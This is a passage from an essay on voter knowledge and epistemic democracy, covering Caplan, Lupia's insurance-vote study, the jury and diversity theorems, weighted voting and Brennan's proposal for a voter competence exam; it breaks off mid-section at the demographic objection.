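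Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, so they may like markets because they have benefited from them. They might also share a political outlook. Caplan tested these explanations by comparing economists with members of the public who had similar incomes, job security, party loyalties and ideology, while also allowing for age, sex and race. About four-fifths of the gap between economists' and the public's beliefs remained. Caplan attributes what remained to economists' knowledge, and uses the same method to estimate what the public would believe if everyone had a doctorate in economics, an example of a simulated informed vote.

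Caplan explains the errors by extending Downs's argument from missing knowledge to false beliefs. People like some beliefs better than others, and may find it pleasant to think that foreigners are to blame for a factory closing. Acting on such a belief can be expensive in private life, as it would be for an importer who refused to deal with foreigners, but a voter loses almost nothing by voting on it. Caplan's term for keeping comfortable false beliefs for this reason is "rational irrationality." According to Tulenheimo and Ronzitti, Brennan reasons in the same way when he says that it can be rational for voters not to bother correcting their own biases.

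Rational ignorance and rational irrationality call for different remedies. A rationally ignorant voter who has never thought about radioactive waste might change sides after reading a good leaflet. Someone who is rationally irrational about radiation would throw the leaflet away, but might agree at once to an X-ray of a child's broken arm, because a mistaken belief could then harm the child. If Caplan is right, free information will not help much on subjects where people have a favourite belief.

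John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues came close to testing this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about the economy under past presidents. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the difference. That fits the idea that people indulge in false beliefs only when they lose little by being wrong. It also fits the simpler explanation that respondents knew better and were cheering for their party. Under either explanation, an election may be more like the unpaid survey, because nobody pays voters for accuracy.

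### Can economists stand in for scientists?

Caplan's argument is weakest where it infers from economists' disagreement with the public that the public is wrong. Comparing people with similar incomes and politics removes the biases that come with income and politics, but not any that economists pick up in graduate school, such as a habit of looking at total output and paying less attention to who loses. This may have mattered for trade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that competition from Chinese imports accounted for about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, and that the damage was concentrated in particular towns. Few economists had expected losses so large and lasting. Workers who told interviewers in 1996 that trade would lead to job losses were not simply confused, even if the country as a whole gained.

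Caplan answers that experts deserve the benefit of the doubt, and that critics should name the bias and show that it explains the gap between economists and the public. This is reasonable for questions with factual answers, such as whether foreign aid takes up much of the budget. But several of the survey's questions asked whether something was "too high", and the answer to that depends on what people want as well as what they know.

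Many questions in natural science have more settled answers than those in economics, so a gap between experts and the public is better evidence that the public is mistaken. It is less clear that people find their mistakes about science comforting, since nobody gets much pleasure from believing that antibiotics kill viruses. In the 2025 study described earlier, Americans nearly always accepted basic science once they heard it, as we would expect of rationally ignorant people. Human evolution is different, and so are some questions about risk, on which toxicologists and the public also disagree.

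*Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), a study of California's Proposition 15, doesn't fit either theory neatly. Voters rejected the 1976 ballot measure, which would have restricted nuclear power. The study surveyed more than 1,000 adults in two rounds. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, and their knowledge had almost nothing to do with whether they liked nuclear power. The belief most closely tied to their view was how likely radioactive waste was to harm future generations. Removing the least knowledgeable voters would probably have changed the result very little, because on average they thought much the same as everyone else. Some people, though, may have disliked nuclear power first and formed their view of the waste afterwards.

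### How Californians voted on car insurance

Another reply to both Downs and Caplan is that information shortcuts, such as the known position of an interested group, can make up for most of the knowledge voters lack. The best-known evidence comes from *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994), a study of five competing car insurance measures that Californians voted on in November 1988.

The measures were long and technical, and party loyalty gave voters little help in choosing between them. The campaigns cost over $80 million, according to a later presentation by Lupia (2004). Most of the money came from insurers, who channelled some of it through groups that sounded like consumer organisations. The only measure to pass was Proposition 103, which promised a 20% cut in rates and which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed. It won 51% of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times'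 *Public's Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds*.

Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked them what the measures would do, such as which ones would introduce no-fault insurance or limit lawyers' fees, and where they thought the insurance industry stood on each. His standard was the votes of those who knew a lot about the measures and also knew the industry's position. The table shows how far two less informed groups were from that standard in the survey data, in percentage points. It lists the sponsors as the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* did.

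| Measure | Sponsor | Knew few facts but knew the industry's position | Knew few facts and not the industry's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 |
| Proposition 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Proposition 103 | Ralph Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 34.8 |

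Knowing only where the insurers stood was almost as useful to voters as knowing what was in the measures. A driver who wants cheaper insurance and learns that insurers are spending millions to defeat a measure has a fair reason to vote for it.

The match is probably less exact than the table suggests. Lupia's quiz gave credit for boxes that respondents left blank if the right answer was "no", so people could reach the well-informed group by guessing. When the score counts only ticked boxes and subtracts a point for each wrong one, the gap widens to between 3 and 8 points for people with the shortcut. It is between 11 and 36 points for people without it, so the main finding holds. A harder problem is that the shortcut was not randomly assigned, so people who knew where the insurers stood may have followed the campaign more closely in ways the quiz missed. The study also shows only that they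 voted like better-informed people, who could have been wrong about what the measures would do.

### When shortcuts fail on technical questions

A similar study of an energy measure had a less encouraging result. In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to get half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling places in San Diego. They first asked each person whether utilities should have to use much more renewable energy even if bills went up. Later questions covered how the person had voted, two facts about the measure and whether the utilities supported it. The utilities were its main opponents, and the campaign against it cost almost $30 million.

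Of the voters, 26.4% had voted against the preference they gave at the start. Most of these were people who wanted more renewable energy but voted no. Neither knowing the facts nor knowing where the utilities stood made a measurable difference to how often people's votes matched their preferences. Burnett and colleagues suggest that many people vote no as a precaution when a measure is hard to understand, which would favour existing policy whatever its merits.

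But some of those no votes may not have been mistakes. Several environmental groups also opposed Proposition 7, because they thought it was badly drafted and would hurt small renewable energy companies. A supporter of wind power who knew only that the utilities opposed it would have seen that as a reason to vote yes. One who knew that environmental groups opposed it too had a good reason to vote no, but would still count as inconsistent in the study. Lupia's shortcut worked well because the insurance measures were largely a fight over money between insurers, lawyers and drivers. Knowing who profits is much less useful when the details of a technical measure determine whether it will work at all.

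The theory behind shortcuts allows for failures like this. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) showed that without credible signals, rational voters can choose the option that is worst for them, and that wealthy groups can take advantage of this. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later argued that voters can learn from an endorser who knows the subject and whom they have reason to trust. That trust can come from shared interests or from outside pressures, such as penalties for lying and rules that make campaigners disclose their spending.

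On technical questions, the people who know the most are often not the people who share a voter's interests. The engineers who understand a reactor best may work for the company that wants to build it, while the campaign group whose values a voter shares may employ no engineers. Voters also get little chance to find out who was right. A driver knows within a year or two whether premiums have gone down, but nobody can check a forecast about buried waste for centuries. Ilya Somin, a law professor who thinks voter ignorance is a strong argument for smaller government, claims in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that shortcuts can't make up for ignorance and sometimes make it worse. Proposition 7 shows how that could happen, but the insurance voters Lupia studied are good evidence that it doesn't have to.

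Cardiff University's *Not so Ignorant After All* (2020) defends voters by pointing out that experts also take most of what they know on trust. On this view, people need to be able to tell who the experts are, and many bad votes are sensible responses to misleading signs of expertise. The remedy would be to improve those signs without restricting the vote. The post concedes that this is much easier to say than to turn into concrete proposals.

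The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a non-expert could choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each of them argues, whether other experts agree, what their credentials are, whether they have something to gain, and how often they have been right before. A voter can check some of this quickly, such as who pays for an advertisement. Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because twenty scientists who all rely on the same study provide little more evidence than one scientist who has read it. Past accuracy is the best guide where there is a record, but there may be none for a new reactor design or a new chemical.

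A test of this ability would be very different from the nine-question science quiz. It might cover who is funding each campaign, which kinds of scientist study the subject and how far they agree. Voters could learn this in an evening, which reduces the time and effort that Downs was worried about. But deciding who should write the questions would be at least as hard as it is for the science quiz, because in many referendums the two sides disagree about which experts are reliable.

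## When a large uninformed electorate beats a few experts: the jury theorem and the diversity theorem

If Downs was right, most voters will never learn much about reactors or groundwater, but they won't necessarily decide badly. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, the majority in a large enough group of barely competent voters is almost certain to be right. This result, the jury theorem, is the best-known mathematical argument for epistemic democracy. It is also an argument against scientific literacy requirements, because excluding less competent voters gains very little if Condorcet's conditions hold.

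Suppose 10,001 people in a county vote on whether to open a storage site for toxic waste. They all want the site, but only if it will stay sealed for a century, so the vote depends on a single factual question. Real referendums usually mix facts with values, and the jury theorem covers only the part of a decision that has a correct answer.

### Condorcet's theorem

The jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is greater than one half, and that people vote for what they believe. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another person's more likely. Under these conditions, the chance of a correct majority increases with the number of voters and approaches certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

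Each vote is like the toss of a coin with a slight bias towards the truth. Suppose each voter in the county is right 51% of the time. One vote then tells us almost nothing, but among 10,001 votes we should expect about 51% to be correct, and luck will usually move that share by only about half a percentage point:

typical error = √(0.51 × 0.49 ÷ 10,001) ≈ 0.005

The majority is wrong only if luck moves the share by a full point, twice the typical amount. That happens about 2% of the time, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. In a bigger county, the expected lead would still be one point, but luck would typically move the share by less.

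Three geologists who vote independently and are each right 90% of the time would reach a correct majority 97.2% of the time, slightly less often than the 10,001 voters (97.7%). Five such geologists would do so 99.1% of the time, and matching them would take about 14,000 voters. Small improvements in competence can replace many voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority vote needs 1,771 voters who are each right 51% of the time to pass 80% accuracy, but only 71 at 55% and 17 at 60%.

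By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right 49% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and the majority of a larger electorate is even more likely to be wrong.

A county's voters can average 51% accuracy even if only 2% of them know the answer and the other 98% guess. The guesses roughly cancel out, so the informed few decide the result. Errors in estimates can cancel out in a similar way. At a cattle fair in 1906, the English scientist Francis Galton collected people's guesses of the weight of an ox and found that the middle guess was within 0.8% of the true figure. About as many people guessed much too high as much too low.

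### Voters of unequal competence

Real voters differ in competence, but a very large electorate will still almost always be right if its members are right more than half the time on average. Suppose 2,001 people in the county are right 60% of the time and the other 8,000 are right only 49% of the time. The majority is right about 99% of the time, so excluding the 8,000 would raise that figure by less than one percentage point.

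But if the 8,000 are right 47% of the time, the majority is right only about 21% of the time, and excluding those 8,000 voters would make a correct decision almost certain. A difference of two percentage points, far too small for any exam to detect in one person, determines whether the filter is nearly useless or extremely valuable. Caplan's evidence that the public's economic mistakes lean in one direction matters so much because even a slight shared lean can outvote the people who know more.

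Small groups are more vulnerable to less accurate members. If a geologist who is right 90% of the time forms a committee with two neighbours who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the neighbours can outvote the geologist. The case for requiring expertise is therefore stronger for a safety board than for an electorate.

### When everyone reads the same report

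Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot prevents people from copying each other's votes, but it does not make their mistakes independent if they all relied on the same information.

Suppose that everyone in the county reads the same consultant's report, and that such reports point to the right answer 80% of the time. When the report is right, each voter has a 60% chance of being right. When it is misleading, that falls to 40%. Overall, each voter is right 56% of the time, so independent voters would almost never produce a wrong majority. But these voters are not independent:

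| Number of voters | Majority right if the report is right | Majority right if the report misleads | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| 10,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |

The last 9.9 million voters add almost nothing, because extra readers cannot correct an error in the report. When the report misleads, a large electorate is more likely to be wrong than a single resident. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this in 2013. Instead of assuming that voters are always better than a coin toss, they assumed only that easy questions are more common than misleading ones. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but their accuracy cannot exceed the chance that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the chance that it points neither way).

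The county needs more reports. If it commissions three independent ones, each right 80% of the time, and a third of the voters read each, the majority will be right whenever at least two of the reports are, which happens about 90% of the time. A literacy requirement would not have the same effect if everyone who passed still read the same single report. People who understood it better might follow it more closely, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Party loyalty can also lead people to make the same errors, and scientific literacy does not reliably prevent this.

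Discussion before a vote makes people's mistakes more alike, but it also spreads evidence that only a few of them had. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, modelled a campaign in which uninformed voters keep meeting each other and a few committed leaders, and each time either copy the other person's opinion or adopt the opposite one. Talking to each other could make the majority less accurate than listening only to the leaders. The damage was greater in networks with a few very well-connected people, whose opinions spread to everyone, than in those where people mostly talked to their neighbours. But nobody in the model gives reasons or looks at evidence, so it describes the spread of rumours better than a well-run public meeting.

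### Voting strategically

Voters who all want the right answer can still have a reason to vote against their own opinion. Suppose the county requires a two-thirds majority to open the site. A resident who has seen signs of a leak realizes that their vote will matter only if exactly 6,667 of the other 10,000 people vote to open it. In that case, twice as many people think the site is safe as think it is dangerous, and their combined evidence far outweighs the resident's own. The resident therefore votes to open the site. If everyone reasons this way, the county approves the site unanimously, whatever the evidence. This doesn't happen under simple majority rule when the evidence is equally strong on both sides, because the other votes cancel out in a tie and the resident has reason to rely on their own evidence.

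This is probably the least serious of the problems in a large election. The resident's reasoning works only if everyone else votes honestly, and few people would think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the chance that one vote decides a large election is so small that even a slight preference for voting honestly would outweigh any strategic advantage.

Abstention is a more common departure from Condorcet's assumptions, and it can help. In the model in *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013), some citizens with weak information abstain so that better-informed people can decide. This would work like a voluntary knowledge requirement, although it depends on people knowing how little they know. But people also abstain because voting takes time. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) shows that if voters correctly see how unlikely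 they are to affect the result, only people for whom voting takes almost no effort will turn out in a very large election. The side with more of those people wins, even if most citizens prefer the other side.

### How much should each vote count?

If voters differ in competence and we know by how much, counting their votes equally is not the most accurate rule. Suppose the county at first thinks a leak is as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. A geologist who is right 90% of the time votes "leak". That vote is nine times as likely if the site will leak as if it won't, so the odds become 9 to 1. A "leak" vote from a resident who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and a "no leak" vote divides them by the same amount.

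Multiplying the odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the most accurate rule gives a voter who is right with probability *p* a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It then adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. In *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, Dietrich later derived a similar rule without assuming anything about how likely a leak was beforehand or how bad each kind of mistake would be.

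| Chance of being right | Effect on the odds | log(p/(1 − p)) | Weight compared with a 60% voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | × 0.82 | −0.20 | −0.5 |
| 50% | × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | × 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |

The geologist deserves about 5.4 times the weight of a resident who is right 60% of the time, so it should take six such residents to outvote the geologist. The weights also explain why adding the two neighbours made the geologist's committee worse. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) shows that adding two people to a group improves it if their combined weight is greater than that of any existing member. The two neighbours, at 0.41 each, fall well short of the geologist's 2.20.

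This is the best formal case for unequal votes. If some people are more often right, counting their votes the same as everyone else's wastes information, whether or not experts have a right to rule or deserve more respect. But the formula supports Mill's extra votes better than it supports a competence exam, because it gives a positive weight to everyone who does better than a coin toss. Barring someone who is right 60% of the time throws away evidence. The formula also gives negative weights to people who are usually wrong, which means counting their votes for the other side, and hardly anyone would accept that in a real election. It also assumes that votes are independent, so if ten geologists all rely on the same borehole data, together they deserve much less than ten times the weight of one.

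A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows each voter's *p*. Take five residents who are each right 60% of the time. With equal votes, their majority is right 68% of the time. Suppose a test wrongly rates one of them at 90%. That person's weight of 5.4 is greater than the other four's combined, so one resident decides the vote and the group is right only 60% of the time. Estlund argues that people may reasonably refuse to be ruled by others whose greater competence nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, goes further and argues that there is no way to identify politically competent voters. That is hard to accept for a purely factual question like the waste site, since a hydrologist's past predictions about other sites would be good evidence of competence. But few voters have made predictions that anyone could check.

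Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes estimating competence with a short test on the subject of the vote. Participants write the questions and rate each other's for relevance, clarity, bias and accuracy, and the organisers drop those with poor ratings. Each person then answers a selection of questions that they neither wrote nor reviewed. Participants lose points for wrong answers, to discourage guessing, but nobody's score can fall to zero. The organisers turn the scores into voting weights with an upper limit, so that no one person can dominate.

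Manfredi proves that if competence varies, any such weights that rise with competence increase the average lead of the correct side, because votes with above-average weight are then right more often than the rest. But this does not prove that decisions improve. The proof uses weights based on people's true competence, which a short test only estimates. Unequal weights also make the result depend on fewer people, which gives luck a larger role. Manfredi's simulations show a net gain in accuracy, but only for the weights and mixtures of voters they cover.

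Manfredi also leaves aside whether people would cheat, for example by giving low ratings to questions their opponents would find easy, and whether a high score shows that someone is likely to be right about the site.

All of these proposals take voters' skills as given. Triossi (2009), in *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin?*, models an election in which voters choose whether to acquire costly information and differ in how well they use it. Majority voting can then fail to combine what voters know, but improving their skills partly corrects this. That is a reason to teach people more science, which doesn't require taking away anyone's vote.

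### Can a diverse group beat the ablest people?

Condorcet's voters only choose between two answers. Landemore relies on a different theorem, about groups that look for a solution together. Suppose that before anyone votes on the waste site, the county has to pick one of four designs for it, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. A geologist can improve the 25-point design into the 50-point one and the 75-point design into the 100-point one, but sees nothing wrong with the 50-point design. A farmer can't improve the 25-point or 75-point designs, but knows that the field floods every spring and can turn the 50-point design into the 75-point one.

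Working alone, the geologist averages 75 points over the four starting points and the farmer about 69. If they take turns, they reach 100 from any starting point. Ten geologists who think alike would still average 75, because they would all get stuck in the same place.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, turned this idea into a theorem that, in their phrase, "diversity trumps ability". They assumed that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that nobody can always find the best one alone, that someone can improve on any solution except the best, and that one type of problem solver is better on average than all the others. If we draw people at random from a pool with unlimited copies of each type, then at some group size the random group outperforms an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger draw.

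They also ran a simulation in which computer agents searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each agent had three step sizes between 1 and 20 and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Ten randomly chosen agents working in turn reached an average value of 96.08, compared with 93.52 for the ten agents that performed best individually.

Landemore uses the diversity theorem to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She concludes that it is safest to include everyone, or to choose people at random when the group has to be small, because nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking a future problem will require. A science exam that the geologist would pass might exclude the farmer, who knows about the flooding.

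In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the diversity theorem is false as stated. If two solutions are equally good, people can move back and forth between them without making progress. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this, but Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. She imagines six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will come up well over fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of the same one. The theorem therefore compares the full set of solvers with the best one alone, after assuming that the full set always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails.

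Hong and Page had said in the original paper that the experts are identical only in the simplified version they presented, and that in a more general version the best performers are merely similar. This answers part of the objection, because real experts often share training and blind spots. But the conclusion still depends on how similar the experts in a particular group actually are.

Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen for the greatest possible diversity did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the result. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that this depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two agents' steps position by position, so it can count agents that use the same three steps as completely different if no step is in the same place in both lists. Thompson's own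 example supports Singer. Her ten best agents use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, while her ten random agents use 19. The random group seems to have done better because it tried more step sizes, which is what most people would mean by diversity.

The case for applying the theorem to politics is weaker. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that under the theorem's assumptions the group always unanimously reaches the right answer, which no electorate does. Romaniega proves an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity, by allowing members to disagree and block each other and making the diverse group slightly less able. This shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, not that ability matters more in real life. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and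 Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models cannot reliably show when.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that in earlier experimental research, diversity mattered more when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Designing a liner for the waste site is closer to the second kind of task.

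The farmer's contribution is still a good reason to involve people other than geologists. But it helps only if the geologist hears about the flooding and changes the design, and a yes-or-no ballot gives the farmer no way to pass that on. Landemore's argument therefore works better for groups that discuss a problem, such as citizens' panels, than for equal votes in a large referendum.

### Good evidence and a wrong majority

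Better reasoning does not always produce a better majority. Cato (2025), in *Rational Incompetence of Voters*, describes voters who have accurate information, interpret it perfectly and are still usually wrong in some situations. His numbers fit the waste site well. Suppose a leak is as likely as not, and that each resident independently looks for a warning sign, such as discoloured soil. The sign is easy to miss, and sometimes it appears at safe sites too:

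| | Site will leak | Site will not leak |
|---|---|---|
| Resident finds a warning sign | 30% | 10% |
| Resident finds nothing | 70% | 90% |

A resident who finds a sign should think a leak is 75% likely (0.3 ÷ 0.4) and vote against the site. A resident who finds nothing should think the site is about 56% likely to be safe (0.9 ÷ 1.6) and vote for it. Each resident reasons correctly and is right 60% of the time on average. But if the site will leak, 70% of residents will find nothing, so a large electorate will almost certainly vote to open it.

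Cato thinks this pattern is common when evidence of a problem is rare. Even where the risk of earthquakes is high, a very strong earthquake is unlikely in any given 50-year period, so most people will see a quiet record whether or not the area is suitable for a nuclear plant.

Restricting the vote to experts doesn't help if their evidence has the same pattern. Cato describes a case in which experts do worse at rejecting leaking sites. Ordinary voters who choose at random reject a leaking site half the time, while a large group of experts almost never rejects one. The experts are almost always right about safe sites, however, so both groups are right half the time overall. The comparison assumes that any experts in the full electorate are too few to affect its result.

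Together, the residents in this example have enough evidence to reach the right answer, but a majority will approve the site whether or not it will leak. About 30% of residents will vote against a site that will leak, and about 10% will vote against a safe one. If the county rejected the site whenever more than 20% voted against it, it would almost always be right. But choosing that threshold requires knowing how often warning signs appear at leaking and safe sites, which is a job for specialists.

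Cato's argument is also weaker if experts have better evidence as well as better reasoning. A geologist with monitoring wells might detect 80% of future leaks, and a majority of such geologists would usually be right about both kinds of site. A literacy exam selects people who can interpret evidence, but Cato's voters already do that perfectly, so they would gain more from seeing the well readings.

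## A competence exam for voters: Jason Brennan's proposal and the case against it

The jury theorem and the models that followed it measure an electorate by how often it gets the answer right. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) argues that citizens can demand more than a good average, because people who have to live with a decision have a right to have competent people make it with reasonable care. In his view, giving every adult a vote violates that right, and an exam for voters would violate it less.

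### From bad juries to bad electorates

Brennan begins with three imaginary juries that each convict a defendant. One pays no attention to the trial, one relies on a conspiracy theory, and one convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. Most people would agree that a government should not knowingly enforce these verdicts, even against defendants who happen to be guilty. Brennan compares the juries to a doctor who lets a witch doctor choose a patient's drug by reading alphabet soup. The patient has grounds to complain even if the drug turns out to be the right one.

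The full argument runs as follows:

1. It is unjust to enforce the verdict of an ignorant, irrational or prejudiced jury, whether or not the verdict is correct.
2. The reason is what Brennan calls the competence principle. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision that incompetent people made or that anyone made incompetently.
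3. Elections and referendums also lead to high-stakes decisions that governments impose by force.
4. Citizens therefore have a right to a competent electorate.
5. Many voters are incompetent, so universal suffrage violates this right.
6. An exam that screened out the worst voters would be less unjust than universal suffrage, and would probably lead to better policies.

The competence principle requires that decision-makers be competent and that they make each decision competently. A jury's good record in other trials doesn't excuse a careless verdict in this one. But an exam checks only the first requirement. A chemist who passed with full marks could still vote against a reactor out of dislike for the governor.

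Step 3 is plausible for a vote on a reactor but weak for one on the design of a state flag. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* accepts Brennan's principle but argues that voters need more competence when more depends on their choice. A country can therefore also satisfy the principle by making careless votes less dangerous. If all the parties offer well-justified policies and the country's institutions are sound, nobody has to lose the right to vote. In a technical referendum, that could mean putting a reactor on the ballot only after the safety regulator has approved the design, so that even if voters chose the worse option, it would be tolerable.

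The argument also has to show why a competent electorate needs competent individuals, since under the jury theorem a group can be competent even when its members are not. Brennan replies briefly that most theorists no longer think such models describe real democracies. He adds that we would throw out a jury's verdict if we learned that some of its members were racists, even if the others were fair. But criminal juries usually have to be unanimous, so a fair-minded person in any of those seats could have blocked the conviction, whereas replacing one careless voter among millions would almost never change the outcome. Brennan answers that a vote is a share of power over other people, however small its effect, and that voters are careless because the effect is so small.

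Real juries also cast some doubt on the remedy. Courts pick jurors at random, remove a few for bias and set no exam. They rely on the trial, where jurors have to sit through the evidence and hear both sides. Screening twelve people is cheap, whereas examining millions would be expensive and would deprive many of them of a right they value. The analogy therefore supports giving voters better evidence at least as strongly as it supports excluding those who fail a test.

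### What the exam would test

Brennan compares the exam to a driving test. In 2011 he proposed that it cover basic social science and basic facts about the candidates. Kogelmann quotes three more specific suggestions from *Against Democracy*: questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey; the test that immigrants take to become US citizens; and a score of at least three out of five on the Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science, which are college-level exams for high-school students. None of these covers natural science, and they differ greatly in difficulty. People can memorise the answers to the citizenship test, while an Advanced Placement exam usually follows a year-long course.

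Suppose that a state is about to hold a referendum on building a reactor and wants a science exam for that vote alone. It could ask three kinds of question:

| What the exam tests | Sample question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General scientific literacy | Why does a drug trial need a control group? | Has little to do with reactors |
| Knowledge of the issue | Where would the plant keep its spent fuel? | Doesn't show whether the plant is a good idea |
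| Knowledge of policy effects | If the measure fails, what will utilities build instead, and at what cost? | Experts disagree about the answer |

Knowledge of policy effects comes closest to voter competence. In Brennan's example, a voter who wants a stronger economy can't choose sensibly between a free-trader and a protectionist without knowing which policy would strengthen it. But an exam that marked one forecast of a reactor's cost as correct would favor one side in the campaign. According to *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons, 2022), Brennan wants to avoid this by limiting the exam to basic facts and largely uncontested claims. That would remove most questions about effects and leave questions about the facts of the issue, which give only rough evidence of competence.

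Knowledge of the issue is still the most defensible basis for an exam on a single referendum. The state could publish twenty questions and their answers a month ahead, and most people could learn them in an evening. The exam would at least exclude anyone who was mistaken about what the vote was on, but it probably wouldn't much improve the judgement of those who passed.

Any version would also fail some competent voters. Brennan imagines a woman called Sally who knows nothing about the candidates but knows which ones her clever, well-qualified sister supports. Sally may vote very well, and Brennan concedes that a test can't easily detect this. The Californians who knew little about the car insurance measures except where the insurers stood were in the same position.

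### Who made the experts boss?

David Estlund accepts more of Brennan's case than most defenders of equal votes do. He agrees that political questions can have correct answers, but he calls the inference that people who know more of them should rule the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) points out that a doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's skill. By the same reasoning, a nuclear engineer who knows that a reactor is safe has good reason to say so at the town meeting, but that knowledge doesn't give the engineer the right to decide for the town.

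Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund thinks its power needs a justification that all qualified points of view can accept. People who believe that their own race should rule don't have a qualified view, so they can't block a law by objecting to racial equality. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if God speaks directly to the pope, atheists can fairly object to laws whose only justification is Catholic doctrine. Estlund doesn't say exactly which views qualify, which is a real gap because the force of the requirement depends on whose objections count. In an exchange with other philosophers, Estlund (2009) explains that "qualified" is meant to be an emptier word than "reasonable", the term that John Rawls used for a similar principle.

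Fairness alone would not justify elections, because tossing a coin is just as fair and much cheaper. Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified people could accept. Even a wrong decision can then bind people, as the verdict of a properly run jury can.

One problem with an exam is that people can agree that some voters are incompetent but disagree about where to draw the line. One resident may think that a voter on the reactor needs to understand radiation, while another thinks that construction costs matter far more. Each could object to an exam that reflected the other's priorities without being crazy or vicious.

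Brennan replies that he only wants to stop incompetent people from being bosses, not to make experts bosses. This answers the charge of fallacy, but somebody still has to decide who is incompetent, and people will dispute that too. Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that this makes an exam unjust, but he asks how unjust and compares it to the voting age. Some 17-year-olds would vote better than many adults, and reasonable people disagree about the limit, but hardly anyone thinks it is a terrible wrong. He argues that universal suffrage is much worse, more like enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent.

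Unlike reaching the voting age, passing an exam depends partly on a child's schooling, and the people who had already passed would choose the government that runs the schools. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* recalls a US legislator's warning, after the abolition of slavery, that a state could require education for voting and then leave formerly enslaved people uneducated. The voters who benefited could let this happen without malice, just by leaving things as they were. Brennan answers that an exam would exclude hardly anyone for good, because people could study for it and companies would sell preparation courses. But richer citizens could buy more of these courses.

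The comparison with juries depends on how bad voters are. Estlund notes that parents do poorly on poll questions about important matters in raising healthy, educated children, yet it would be rash to conclude that they can't make good decisions. Brennan has a better reply, which is that Estlund's requirement also counts against democracy. A sensible person might object to living under the decisions of incompetent voters, and if that objection counts as qualified, universal suffrage fails the requirement too. Estlund can answer that equal votes at least don't require the government to rank its citizens. But if both systems fail, the choice between them depends largely on their results, and Brennan admits that nobody knows how well an exam would work. He suggests trying one in a single state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire.

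Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy lets everyone vote and still puts particularly competent people in charge, and that it avoids both the dispute over who is competent and the demographic objection. This is a strong argument against an exam for general elections. It doesn't apply to referendums, where voters decide the policy themselves, although it might be a reason to hold fewer of them.

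### The demographic objection

Suppose that 70% of citizens belong to one social group and 30% to another. In the larger group 60% pass the exam, and in the smaller group 30% do. Out of every 100 citizens, 42 members of the larger group and 9 members of the smaller one can then vote:

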